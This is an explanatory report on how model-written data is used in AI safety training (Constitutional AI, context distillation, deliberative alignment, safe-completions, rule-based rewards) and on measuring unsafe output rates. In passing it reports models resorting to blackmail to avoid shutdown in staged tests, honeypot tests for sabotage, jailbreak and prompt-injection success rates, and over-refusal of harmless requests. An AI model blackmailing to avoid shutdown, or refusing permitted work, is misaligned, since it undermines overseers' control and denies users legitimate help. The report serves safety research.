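# Synthetic data for safety training and its effect on training speed and unsafe output rates

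## Safety training, model-written data, and what is being measured

Synthetic data is training text that a language model wrote in whole or in part. Safety training shapes how a model handles harmful requests and how it acts when it could do damage. The data for safety training once came mostly from people, who wrote good answers to dangerous questions and ranked the answers that models gave. Language models now write much of it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the model's training sources, along with web text and public and private datasets.

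Synthetic data is usually said to make safety training faster and to result in models that produce less unsafe output. Both claims are hard to assess without knowing what was measured. "Faster" has at least four meanings, and an unsafe output rate depends on the test prompts, the number of tries and the grader.

### The stages of training

In pretraining, a developer trains a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The result is a base model, which can continue any text but has no settled habits as an assistant. Synthetic data at this stage consists of articles, stories and reports about how an AI should act. Developers can mix these documents into pretraining or into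 midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. They can also train a finished base model on them, which is called synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF). *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used SDF with 14 million tokens of fictional stories about AIs that behave well.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The developer collects example conversations and trains the model to reproduce the assistant's side of them. For safety, a typical example pairs a harmful request with a response that either refuses or helps only with the harmless part. A model can write the request, the response or both.

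Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between the answers, the developer trains a reward model to predict their choices, and the reward model then scores new answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the pairs without a separate reward model. Models can both write the answers and choose between them. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) gives the example of SPA-VL, a set of 100,000 items for models that read images. Each item has an image, an instruction, a chosen answer and a rejected one, and the set covers six domains of harm.

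In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The model always writes the answers, but the source of the prompts and the scores varies. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their comparisons with SFT because it is quicker to iterate on, and they report similar effects when they used the same prompts in reinforcement learning.

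### Why developers turned to model-written data

Cost is the plainest reason to use synthetic data in safety training. Bengio and colleagues call the work after pretraining "highly labour-intensive" and say that synthetic data is making it less so. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) likewise attributes the success of synthetic data at this stage to narrow objectives for which human annotation is costly or slow. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated safety graders, gives some idea of the work involved. Its researchers labelled 2,370 model answers themselves and hired a labelling service for 4,272 more. Even then, people labelled only answers that an automatic grader had already flagged, because labelling the rest would have used up the budget on obvious refusals.

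Paying for human judgement does not guarantee its quality either. Bengio, Clare and colleagues note in *Second Key Update* (2025) that human feedback can be inconsistent, systematically flawed or incomplete.

Grading also exposes people to harmful content, because anyone who grades answers to requests for weapons or abuse material has to read them. Anthropic uses crowd workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, and its contracts require the platforms that employ them to meet wellness standards. This suggests that the company takes the hazard seriously, but it doesn't measure how much synthetic data reduces exposure.

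The last reason, which may matter most for safety, is that some situations hardly occur in human-made data. Nearly all the harmlessness exercises used to train Anthropic's Claude 4 models were plain chats in which the model had no tools. The finished models sometimes resorted to blackmail in staged scenarios where they worked as agents, and Kutasov and colleagues attribute this largely to the gap in the training data. No archive of human-written transcripts covers an AI agent that could avoid shutdown by blackmailing an engineer, but Claude could write tens of thousands of such scenarios.

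*Qwen-Scope* (2026) approaches the same problem more systematically. The researchers pass an existing safety dataset through a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into separate features. They then generate examples aimed at safety-relevant features that the dataset misses. They reason that a pretrained model already represents the concept of harmful content, so later training only has to link that concept to an action such as refusing. If so, a small amount of well-targeted data could have a large effect.

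### Four meanings of "training speed"

Training speed can mean data efficiency, the number of examples or tokens a developer needs to bring the unsafe output rate down to a given level. Kutasov and colleagues report that training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 85 million tokens of staged dilemmas cut its rate of misconduct in similar test scenarios to about 1%. A different dataset, in which users ask for advice on ethical dilemmas, achieved the same improvement with 3 million tokens, 28 times fewer.

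Another measure of training speed is the number of optimiser steps, or small adjustments to a model's weights, before the loss falls. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the training text. It is easy to track, but a low loss shows only that the model predicts the text well. A model that trains on its own unedited answers starts with a low loss because it already assigns those answers high probability, and its behaviour may barely change.

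A third measure is total computing, which should include the computing used to generate the data. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and generating text takes about two. Suppose an 80-billion-parameter model writes five drafts for each one the developer keeps, and an 8-billion-parameter model trains once on the kept drafts. Each kept token then takes 48 billion operations in training and 800 billion in generation. A new method that halved the dataset but needed ten drafts instead of five would reduce the total by less than 3%. The 28-fold gain above is a gain in training tokens. The pipeline behind the smaller dataset had Claude draft and review each prompt, then answer it and rewrite the answer, so the saving in computing must be smaller than the token counts suggest, unless the larger dataset took as much work per token.

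Token counts also omit the calendar time and human labour spent designing a dataset, which may take months even if training on it takes an afternoon. Kutasov and colleagues describe working through many variants of their datasets as one of the most important elements of the work. Reported costs can also be incomplete. Bengio and colleagues cite a reported cost of about $10,000 for fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3 on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, both models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. That figure excludes the cost of training R1 and pretraining V3.

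### What counts as unsafe

The unsafe output rate is the share of test prompts on which a human or automated judge counts the model's response as unsafe. Some developers publish the complement, such as Anthropic's harmless response rate, which is the share of harmful requests to which the model's response did not facilitate the harm. Anthropic reports this rate over 16 policy areas and seven languages. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% with no system prompt (the instructions a product places before a conversation) and 99.53% with the system prompt from Anthropic's chat product. These scores correspond to unsafe output rates of 5.33% and 0.47%, an elevenfold difference with the same model weights. Researchers who credit a training method with a drop of that size therefore need to show that the system prompt stayed the same.

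Attack success rate (ASR) is the unsafe output rate on prompts that ask for harmful content or try to defeat a model's refusals. The name is slightly misleading because ASR usually measures the share of harmful goals that an attacker achieves, and the attacker may get many attempts at each goal (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, *Comparison requires valid measurement*, 2026). Bengio and colleagues (2025) found that attackers with ten tries succeeded about half the time at prompt injection, which means feeding a model inputs designed to get around its safeguards.

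A misalignment rate measures how often a model misbehaves on its own initiative. Testers build a honeypot evaluation, a staged scenario that offers the model an unethical way to reach its goal, and count how often the model takes it. The main figures in *Teaching Claude Why* are averages over three of these evaluations, which test for blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime. Small details of a scenario can change the rate. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Anthropic, writing in 2026 about automated research on alignment, calls staged evaluations "only proxies for real-world misalignment", which seems right.

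A model that refuses every request would score zero on all of these rates, so tests also need to measure over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. In Anthropic's tests, the chat product's instructions cut Fable 5.1's unsafe answers elevenfold and raised its over-refusal rate only from 0% to 0.34%. The trade-off is not always this favorable. On cyber-related tests of its coding agent in June 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

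### Why the judge and the prompts change the figure

People cannot read every answer in a large test, so most published rates come from automated judges. Some judges merely search for stock phrases of refusal. Most are now language models that read the request and the response and return a verdict, and they make two kinds of error. Chouldechova and colleagues set out the consequence in a formula. Let α be the true unsafe rate, TPR the share of unsafe answers that the judge catches, and FPR the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. The expected measured rate is then

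TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In their example, two systems are equally unsafe (α = 0.5) and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured unsafe rate is 0.46 for one and 0.60 for the other. These rates would result if the judge correctly flagged 76% of the first system's unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 16% of its safe ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second system.

A judge's accuracy can also change between tests of the same model before and after training, because safety training on synthetic data changes the model's style as well as its conduct. False alarms obscure changes in low unsafe rates. If a judge catches 90% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, halving the true unsafe rate from 2% to 1% lowers the measured rate only from 6.7% to about 5.9%.

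*A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four judges with human labels, using answers that attacks had drawn from four open-weight models. Of the 6,642 answers that an initial judge had flagged as harmful, people confirmed 1,437, or about 22% (the paper swaps this percentage with its complement). On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless answers, the four judges did little better than chance. One widely used judge was right 45% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to undisguised requests and 58% on Gemma-27-B's. Attack rankings could reverse when each attack's success rate was multiplied by the share of flags that people confirmed. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest rate after this adjustment.

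One judge had already labelled every answer in the sample harmful, so the sample leaves out plain refusals, which are easy to judge, and any harmful answers that judge missed. This result is therefore strong evidence against trusting a single judge under attack, but weaker evidence about routine tests. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found only moderate correlation between judges' verdicts on individual answers and therefore reports results under several judges.

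Test prompts that aren't clearly harmful can inflate a model's unsafe output rate, because answering them may be counted as unsafe. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed a set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts by Chu and colleagues and found that one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts on political activities, they judged that one clearly violated the relevant usage policy, seven were borderline and two were harmless.

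The number of tries has an even larger effect. If one try succeeds with probability p, at least one of K independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. For a prompt that works 1% of the time, 392 tries give a 98% chance of success. Chu and colleagues reported a 31% success rate for their plain prompts on Llama 2 7B Chat, with one answer per prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 answers per prompt at a high randomness setting and got 83% without any attack technique, though they used a different judge, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Repeated tries can also shrink the benefit of training. Training that halves the chance of an unsafe answer from 2% to 1% per try lowers the chance of at least one unsafe answer in 100 tries only from 87% to 63%.

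### Percentages and sampling error

A relative reduction in the unsafe output rate means little without the starting rate. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 20 of 100 test prompts before safety training and to 10 of 100 afterwards. The rate has fallen by 10 percentage points, which is a relative reduction of 50%, or a factor of 2. A fall from 2% to 1% is the same relative reduction, but it prevents one unsafe answer per 100 prompts instead of ten.

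A hundred prompts are also only a sample of the requests a model might receive. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a rate p measured on n independent prompts as √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% interval as 1.96 standard errors to either side of the rate. For a measured rate of 20% on 100 prompts, the standard error is 4 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 12% to 28%. For a rate of 10%, it runs from about 4% to 16%. Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many prompts.

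This formula relies on the central limit theorem, a large-sample approximation that works poorly for small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations in which 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time at 100 prompts. The approximation is worst when the unsafe rate is near zero, as it is after successful safety training. If a model gives no unsafe answers in a test, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the test has proved the model perfectly safe. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older formula that works reasonably well for rates near 0% or 100%.

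| Unsafe answers | Standard error (percentage points) | Usual 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | 4.0 | 12.2% to 27.8% | 13.3% to 28.9% |
| 10 of 100 | 3.0 | 4.1% to 15.9% | 5.5% to 17.4% |
| 0 of 100 | 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% |
| 200 of 1,000 | 1.3 | 17.5% to 22.5% | 17.6% to 22.6% |
| 100 of 1,000 | 0.9 | 8.1% to 11.9% | 8.3% to 12.0% |
| 0 of 1,000 | 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.4% |

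Overlapping intervals do not show whether training helped. If the two tests used separate prompts, the interval for the fall from 20% to 10% runs from about 0.2 to 19.8 percentage points, which barely excludes zero. Miller recommends giving both models the same prompts and analysing the difference prompt by prompt. If training fixed 12 of the 20 unsafe answers and introduced 2 new ones, the interval would narrow to between 2.9 and 17.1 points without any additional prompts.

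Intervals should be wider when several test items derive from one source, because those items carry less information than the same number of independent ones. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on one reading test. Model-written tests are especially prone to the problem because a model can turn a single scenario into any number of variants. Anthropic's test of influence operations, for instance, has 160 conversations based on only 16 scenarios. None of these intervals accounts for a mistaken judge, and adding prompts does not reduce the judge's bias.

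### Who wrote the data

The generating model, or teacher, writes the training data, and the trained model, or student, learns from it. The two can be related in three ways.

A model can write its own training data. The best-known example is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers under a list of written principles. Kutasov and colleagues also used Claude Sonnet 4 to write the advice dataset on which they trained the same model. They chose it over the larger Claude Opus 4 because Opus 4 was more prone to the misconduct they wanted to remove. Self-written data usually differs from what the model would say by default. In this case, the researchers added instructions that encouraged answers in line with Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act) and had the model rewrite its first attempts.

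The teacher can instead be another model of the same family. "Same family" can mean that both models were fine-tuned from the same base weights, or that they come from one developer's line, with similar data and methods but separate pretraining. The difference matters for the traits a student inherits from its teacher, which can pass through data that looks unrelated to them.

The teacher can also be unrelated to the student, as when a developer fine-tunes an open-weight model on answers from a competitor's system. The two models are then less likely to share habits and blind spots, and the teacher's style differs more from the student's.

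Published descriptions often don't make clear how the model that wrote the data is related to the model trained on it. For example, the "other models" in Anthropic's account of its training data could be earlier Claude models, another company's models, or both.

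## How a model writes, revises and filters safety examples

Producing a single safety dataset often takes several models. One writes the requests, another answers them and a third selects which answers to keep. All three may be versions of the model that is later trained on the dataset. Most pipelines start from a list of harms, generate requests and first answers, revise the answers, then filter the examples and remove duplicates.

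### One request from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants a model to respond well when someone asks, "How can I read my ex's email without them knowing?"

People first turn a company policy or the researchers' own judgement into a list of harms or principles. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) combines a list of risky topics with a list of attack styles, such as role play or deliberate misspelling. *STAR-1* (2025) uses eight categories of harm and writes a separate policy for each. For the email request, a useful entry would rule out help with getting into another person's account and allow advice on securing one's own. Lists fail mostly because they leave harms out. For example, if "hacking" is defined as attacks on companies and "stalking" as following someone in the street, no one will generate requests about getting into a former partner's inbox.

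A model then turns each entry, usually with a few sample requests, into many new requests. From the email entry it might produce the plain question, one in which the user claims to be writing a novel, and one in which the user suspects an affair. It should also produce similar but harmless requests, such as "How do I find my ex's old emails in my inbox?" Without them, the trained model may learn to refuse any request that mentions an ex and email. Generated requests tend to repeat a few phrasings, and models also mislabel them. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) reports that human labels agreed with 85% of the automatic labels that marked a prompt as fine to answer, and with 90% of those that called for a firm refusal.

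Next, a model answers each request. Developers often use a "helpful-only" model, which has had no safety training, so its first answer to the email question would probably explain how to get past the login. That answer can serve as a draft to revise or as the rejected half of a preference pair. A model with safety training may instead return a stock refusal, which leaves nothing to revise and teaches the student model little beyond the stock phrase.

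In the critique step, a model receives the request, the first answer and one of the principles, and writes down what is wrong. Here it might write that the answer helps someone invade another person's privacy and probably break the law. The model then rewrites the answer, ideally declining to help with the account, mentioning that a lawyer can request messages through a court if a dispute depends on them, and offering to help secure the user's own accounts. Too many rounds can make an answer worse. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) includes a sample about shoplifting in which the model called the answer perfect in its second critique. In its fourth, it objected that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, though nothing in the request suggested a child.

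A judge then scores the revised answer, sometimes with access to the policy. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) describes a simple version of this step for preference pairs. A vulnerable model wrote the rejected answer and a safety-trained model wrote the chosen one. The researchers kept the pair only if Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, labeled the chosen answer safe and the rejected one unsafe. If the vulnerable model had refused the email request, they would have discarded that pair.

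Filtering reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. Suppose 5% of 100,000 revised answers are unsafe, and the judge catches 90% of those and wrongly discards 5% of the safe ones. The developer keeps 90,750 answers, of which 500, or about 0.6%, are unsafe. The judge also discards 4,750 safe answers, which are unlikely to be a random sample. It is most likely to discard careful answers to borderline questions, which are the hardest to replace. Judges may also favour text from their own model family.

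Removing duplicates makes the set of surviving examples smaller and more varied. Software compares examples by shared runs of words or by embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. A loose setting leaves thousands of copies of the same polite refusal, while a strict one can delete the harmless question about old emails because it resembles the harmful one. The contrast between those two questions is the most important thing for the student model to learn. The same comparison should also remove examples that resemble test prompts, or the measured unsafe output rate will partly reflect memorization.

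Finally, the developer mixes the examples with ordinary helpful conversations and trains the student on them. In SFT, the student usually trains only on the request and the final answer, without the principle, the critique or the first draft.

The mix of examples can damage a model even when each example is sound. Mu and colleagues trained one model on human safety rankings, and it refused every harmless prompt in their evaluation set. This tendency to refuse also gave it a perfect safety score. Only a third of the harmless prompts in the rankings came with a badly ranked refusal, so the reward model's training data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. Safety data made up 1% of that training set. People produced these rankings, so the problem is not limited to synthetic data, though a generator that produces refusals with little effort makes it easy to repeat.

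### Constitutional AI

Most of this pipeline comes from Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in December 2022. Bai and colleagues wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels of which answers were harmful. They replaced those labels with 16 written principles, which they say they chose in an ad hoc way for research. Their largest models had 52 billion parameters. The method now matters mainly because later methods build on it.

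In the first stage, critique and revision, the researchers took 42,496 harmful prompts that people had written and had a model write 140,335 more after seeing examples. A helpful-only model answered each prompt, then criticised and revised its answer four times, using a randomly drawn principle each time. Early on, it sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, so the researchers added worked examples to its instructions. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on all four revisions, along with ordinary answers to 135,296 helpfulness prompts. The model they trained was therefore different from the one that wrote the revisions, though both came from the same series of Anthropic models.

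The first revision removed most of the harmful content, and later ones brought smaller gains while scores for pure helpfulness fell. Using more principles did not raise harmlessness scores, although Bai and colleagues thought it made the answers more varied. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. When the researchers skipped them and asked directly for a revision, small models did worse but large ones did about as well. The researchers kept the critiques mainly because they make the process easier to inspect.

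In the second stage, the fine-tuned model from the first stage wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model then read the prompt, both answers and a principle, and chose between (A) and (B). For the email request, (A) might decline and mention the courts while (B) declines and scolds the user for jealousy. To make the preference labels, the researchers took the probabilities that the feedback model gave to the two letters and scaled them to sum to one, so probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 would become a label of 0.75 for (A). These soft labels worked much better than labels that recorded only the chosen answer.

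When the feedback model wrote out its reasoning before choosing, its choices became more accurate but also nearly certain, and the student model then learned to give extreme answers. The researchers fixed this by restricting the label probabilities to between 40% and 60%, though this seems to be only a workaround.

A preference model was trained on 182,831 harmlessness comparisons labelled by a model and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons labelled by people. It then scored answers during reinforcement learning, which used another 491,142 harmful prompts written by a model. People wrote only about 6% of the harmful prompts used in that phase.

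Crowdworkers evaluated the models by holding conversations in which two models answered at each turn, and picking the better answer. They made 8,135 comparisons for harmlessness and 10,274 for helpfulness. The researchers converted these into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess, in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. After the first stage alone, the model was more harmless than the helpful-only model but less harmless than one trained on human harmlessness labels. After reinforcement learning, it was more harmless than both, and it was less harmful than the model trained on human labels at the same level of helpfulness.

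This comparison somewhat favors the new method. The researchers told the crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one when both were harmless. Bai and colleagues note that the rival model was trained on human labels collected before that instruction, which had probably taught it to be evasive. Elo scores are also relative, so they don't measure the rate of unsafe output. The paper also includes an absolute measure, for which a model estimated harmfulness from 0 to 4 on 256 answers to each of 64 hand-picked prompts. On that measure, harmfulness fell during training for both the constitutional models and the model trained on human harmlessness labels. These results suggest that model-written labels could replace human ones without an obvious increase in harmfulness, and with fewer evasive answers.

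Too much training made the models harsh or led them to add boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to answers where it made no sense. A preference model rewards answers that resemble those it was trained to prefer, and the student model had learned to use phrases that scored well.

Developers later moved from principles such as "choose the response that is less harmful" to detailed policies, because such principles leave the model to decide what counts as harm. Constitutional AI discarded the text of the principles after producing the labels, whereas OpenAI's later methods train the student on reasoning that refers to the policy. Some newer pipelines review the requests as well as the answers, as Anthropic's did for the dataset of advice on ethical dilemmas.

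### Context distillation

A simpler method is for a developer to put an instruction before the email request, such as "Protect the privacy of people outside this conversation, and offer a lawful alternative when you decline." This will probably improve the model's answer. The developer then removes the instruction and trains a model on the original request and the improved answer. This process, called context distillation, teaches the trained model to act as if the instruction were still there.

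Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They wrote the training loss as

L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) ).

Here p₀ is the original model, C is the hidden context, X is text and p_θ is the student. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's predictions are from those the original model makes when given C, and it is zero when they match. In practice, developers often sample answers from the original model with the context and run ordinary SFT on them. This is nearly equivalent, because the average SFT loss on such answers equals the divergence plus a constant that doesn't depend on the student.

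The student is meant to learn how a model behaves after reading the instruction, so it has to be fine-tuned on examples of that behaviour rather than on the instruction itself. Askell and colleagues illustrate the difference with a context that counts from 1 to 63. A model that reads this context will predict 64 next, whereas a model fine-tuned on it will predict more text that begins at 1.

The context consisted of 14 sample conversations with a polite and accurate assistant, none of which showed it resisting a harmful request. In the larger models, distillation lowered an automatic toxicity score about as much as the full context did on 1,000 prompts, half labelled toxic. Contractors preferred the model given the full context in about 53% of comparisons, so distillation may work slightly less well.

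*Llama 2* applied the method to safety. The researchers put a sentence such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before each harmful prompt, varying the adjectives automatically. They then trained the model on the prompts and its own answers, without the added sentence. Instructions tailored to the prompt's category worked better. For example, if annotators had labeled a prompt as misinformation, the researchers added an instruction to refute the claim and then give evidence.

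The method also led to more false refusals on harmless prompts, so the researchers used it only on harmful ones. Even there, if the original answer was already good, the distilled answer was often vague and full of generic concern. The researchers therefore scored both answers with a safety reward model and used the distilled one only when it scored higher. This helped most on prompts that the model had handled very badly. The evidence is a shift in reward-model scores, and the paper gives no separate unsafe output rate for this step.

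The student model learns from a hidden instruction only where it changes the teacher's answers. If a policy has a clause about shared family accounts but no training request involves one, the student gets no examples of how to apply that clause. The teacher may also fail to follow part of a long instruction, and the student will then learn from answers that don't follow it.

Recent work mostly changes who writes the answers. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) studies the case where the teacher and student are the same model, but only the teacher is given the context. In the older, off-policy form, the teacher writes the answers. In the on-policy form, the student writes them, and the teacher supplies the target probabilities for each token.

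Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, compared off-policy and on-policy distillation on a safety task, classifying text from datasets of tweets and hate speech. They used a system prompt that others had optimised for the task, and tested on 500 items. Llama-3.1-8B scored 70.7% without the prompt, 75.3% with it, 77.2% after off-policy distillation and 79.6% after on-policy distillation. Scores for Qwen2.5-7B rose in the same order, from 69.1% to 78.1%. For Llama-3.2-3B, both kinds of distillation raised the score from 30.7% to about 83%. Each score has a standard error of nearly 2 points, so the gain over the untrained model is clear, but it is unclear which form of distillation works better. The task also measures how well a model recognises hateful text, which is a different skill from declining to write it.

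### Deliberative alignment

*Deliberative alignment*, which OpenAI published in December 2024, combines a hidden policy with a model that reasons before it answers. OpenAI used this method for its o-series models. In GPT-5, it replaced the method with safe-completions, which reuse the earlier method's first stage.

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. It gives the model a harmful request and the section of its safety policy on that kind of harm. For the email request, that would be the privacy section. The model writes out its reasoning and then an answer. In its reasoning, it might note that the user wants to enter someone else's account, find the rule against that, and look for help that the policy allows. A judge model that can also read the policy scores each result, and OpenAI discards those with low scores. OpenAI then removes the policy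 from the prompt and fine-tunes on the request, the reasoning and the answer.

This student trains on reasoning that cites the rules, unlike the students in Constitutional AI, so it learns to recall the policy when a relevant request arrives. In a published example, a user asked in a simple cipher how to take untraceable payments for a pornographic website. The o1 model decoded the message, worked through the policy on helping people evade the police, and refused. Reinforcement learning followed the fine-tuning, and the same judge model supplied the rewards.

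People wrote the policies, but OpenAI says it needed no human-labelled answers or reasoning. The model that wrote the examples seems to have then been trained on them, since OpenAI describes further fine-tuning of the helpful model and names no outside teacher. The judge both filtered the examples and provided the reward. This is efficient, but if the judge misinterpreted a policy, the error would affect both stages.

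OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on StrongREJECT, a set of attempts to get around a model's refusals, and on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. It reports that o1 resisted attacks better and refused fewer harmless requests. This is good evidence that o1 was safer than the other models, but weaker evidence that the synthetic data made it safer, because o1 also reasoned at length and differed from the other models in many other ways.

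*STAR-1* offers an open version of the method. The researchers drew on published usage policies from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. GPT-4o sorted requests into the eight harm categories, and the researchers attached the matching policy to each request. They then gave the resulting 41,000 combinations of request, category and policy to DeepSeek-R1, which wrote the reasoning and answers.

### Safe-completions

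Deliberative alignment still taught the model to decide whether to comply or refuse. This works poorly when the same information can be used for good or harm. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) give the example of a technical question about igniting fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's o3 answered it in full, but refused to give the same information when the wording was slightly more sinister.

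Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, judges the answer and puts less weight on guessing what the user intends. Under the hidden policy, the writing model now chooses whether to answer directly, give general guidance without operational detail, or decline with a reason and an alternative. The email request calls for the third option. Someone who asks how account recovery works after losing a phone might be locked out of their own account or trying to enter another person's, so a general description of the official process would suit both cases. What the paper calls a "base reasoning model" writes the examples, and a judge with access to the policy removes unsafe ones.

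Reinforcement learning then uses two reward models. One scores safety, s, from 0 to 1, with intermediate values for minor breaches. The other scores helpfulness, h, also from 0 to 1, and gives credit for useful alternatives as well as for doing what the user asked. The reward is their product:

r = h × s.

Suppose a bare refusal of the email request scores h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1. A refusal that explains the legal route might score h = 0.6 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.6. Hints about getting into the account might score h = 0.7 and s = 0.4, for a reward of 0.28, and full instructions would have s = 0, for a reward of 0. The model therefore gets the highest reward by being as useful as it can without breaching the policy.

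Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which is weaker evidence for the method because those models differ in many respects. A reasoning model graded four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. In the matched pair, safe-completion training made answers safer on prompts with unclear intent and left safety about the same on harmless and malicious ones, though it declined slightly on malicious requests about illicit activity. GPT-5 Thinking showed broader safety gains over o3, of 9 percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and 10 on malicious ones.

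Helpfulness rose in both comparisons. On malicious prompts in the matched pair, it rose by more than a point on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a flat refusal 1 and a refusal with concrete alternatives up to 3. Safe-completion training rewards the second kind of refusal. Human reviewers, who did not see this scale, also found the safe-completion model more helpful. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they favoured it in 53% of matched comparisons and the refusal-trained model in 30%, with the rest tied. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They also rated 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's answers safe, compared with 85% of o3's.

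The remaining unsafe answers were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, a grading model rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. This share can fall either because a model makes fewer serious mistakes or because it makes more minor ones. An increase in minor mistakes may partly explain the matched pair's result on malicious requests about illicit activity, but it can't explain the biological result, because GPT-5 Thinking was also safer overall on those prompts.

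OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) makes the picture less uniform. All the GPT-5 models had safe-completion training, including gpt-5-main, which replaced GPT-4o for quick answers. The card reports the share of answers to known jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals, that a grading model did not find unsafe. Turned into unsafe output rates, its figures are:

| Type of harmful prompt | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | gpt-5-main | GPT-4o |
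|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 0.5% | 1.5% | 6.6% | 6.3% |
| Violence | 0.1% | 0.8% | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Abuse, disinformation, hate | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.2% | 1.9% |
| Sexual content | 0.5% | 0.9% | 3.3% | 3.9% |

The reasoning model improved on its predecessor in every row, while gpt-5-main was slightly worse than GPT-4o in three of the four. On a separate test built to resemble real conversations, gpt-5-main did significantly better on illicit requests, which OpenAI credits to safe-completions. It did significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation, though OpenAI's reviewers judged the sexual-exploitation failures low in severity. The method may need a model that can reason about the policy before it answers, but the two pairs of models differ in too many ways to be sure.

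*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider shift toward explanations and safer alternatives. Its own method still either answers or refuses a request, but aims to make the refusals more constructive.

### Rule-based rewards

A policy that a model has learned is harder to change than one in its prompt. If OpenAI rewrote its privacy rules, it would have to regenerate the examples and retrain the model. Updating human rankings takes even longer, because annotators need new instructions and may have to redo old work. OpenAI developed rule-based rewards with this problem in mind. Its *From hard refusals to safe-completions* says the company developed them for GPT-4.

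Mu and colleagues break a policy into propositions, yes-or-no statements about an answer. For the email request, these might include "the answer declines", "the answer criticises the user" and "the answer gives some of the help requested". A grader model estimates the probability that each is true. Rules then rank the combinations, so that a plain refusal beats a judgmental one and either beats instructions for getting into the account. The total reward is

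R_total = R_helpful + Σ wᵢφᵢ,

where R_helpful comes from an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness, each φᵢ is a feature such as the probability of a proposition, and each wᵢ is a weight.

A helpful-only model writes the answers used to set the weights. For each of about 6,700 prompts, it writes an ideal answer, two with chosen faults, and one with forbidden content. The pipeline checks that each answer has the intended traits and regenerates any that don't. It then adjusts the weights until each better answer outscores each worse one by a margin of 1. This takes a couple of minutes on a laptop because there are so few weights. The ideal answers also serve as supervised fine-tuning data.

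The researchers compared this with training on human safety rankings for the same prompts, using models about the size of GPT-4. The first two columns below come from human reviewers who did not know which model wrote which answer. The third comes from Llama Guard 2, which graded answers to 790 unsafe prompts from real users.

| Training | Unsafe answers | Over-refusal | Unsafe answers to real users' prompts |
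|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 6.4% | 1.9% | 14.3% |
| Human safety rankings | 0.0% | 15.3% | 1.2% |
| Rule-based rewards | 2.7% | 3.0% | 4.8% |

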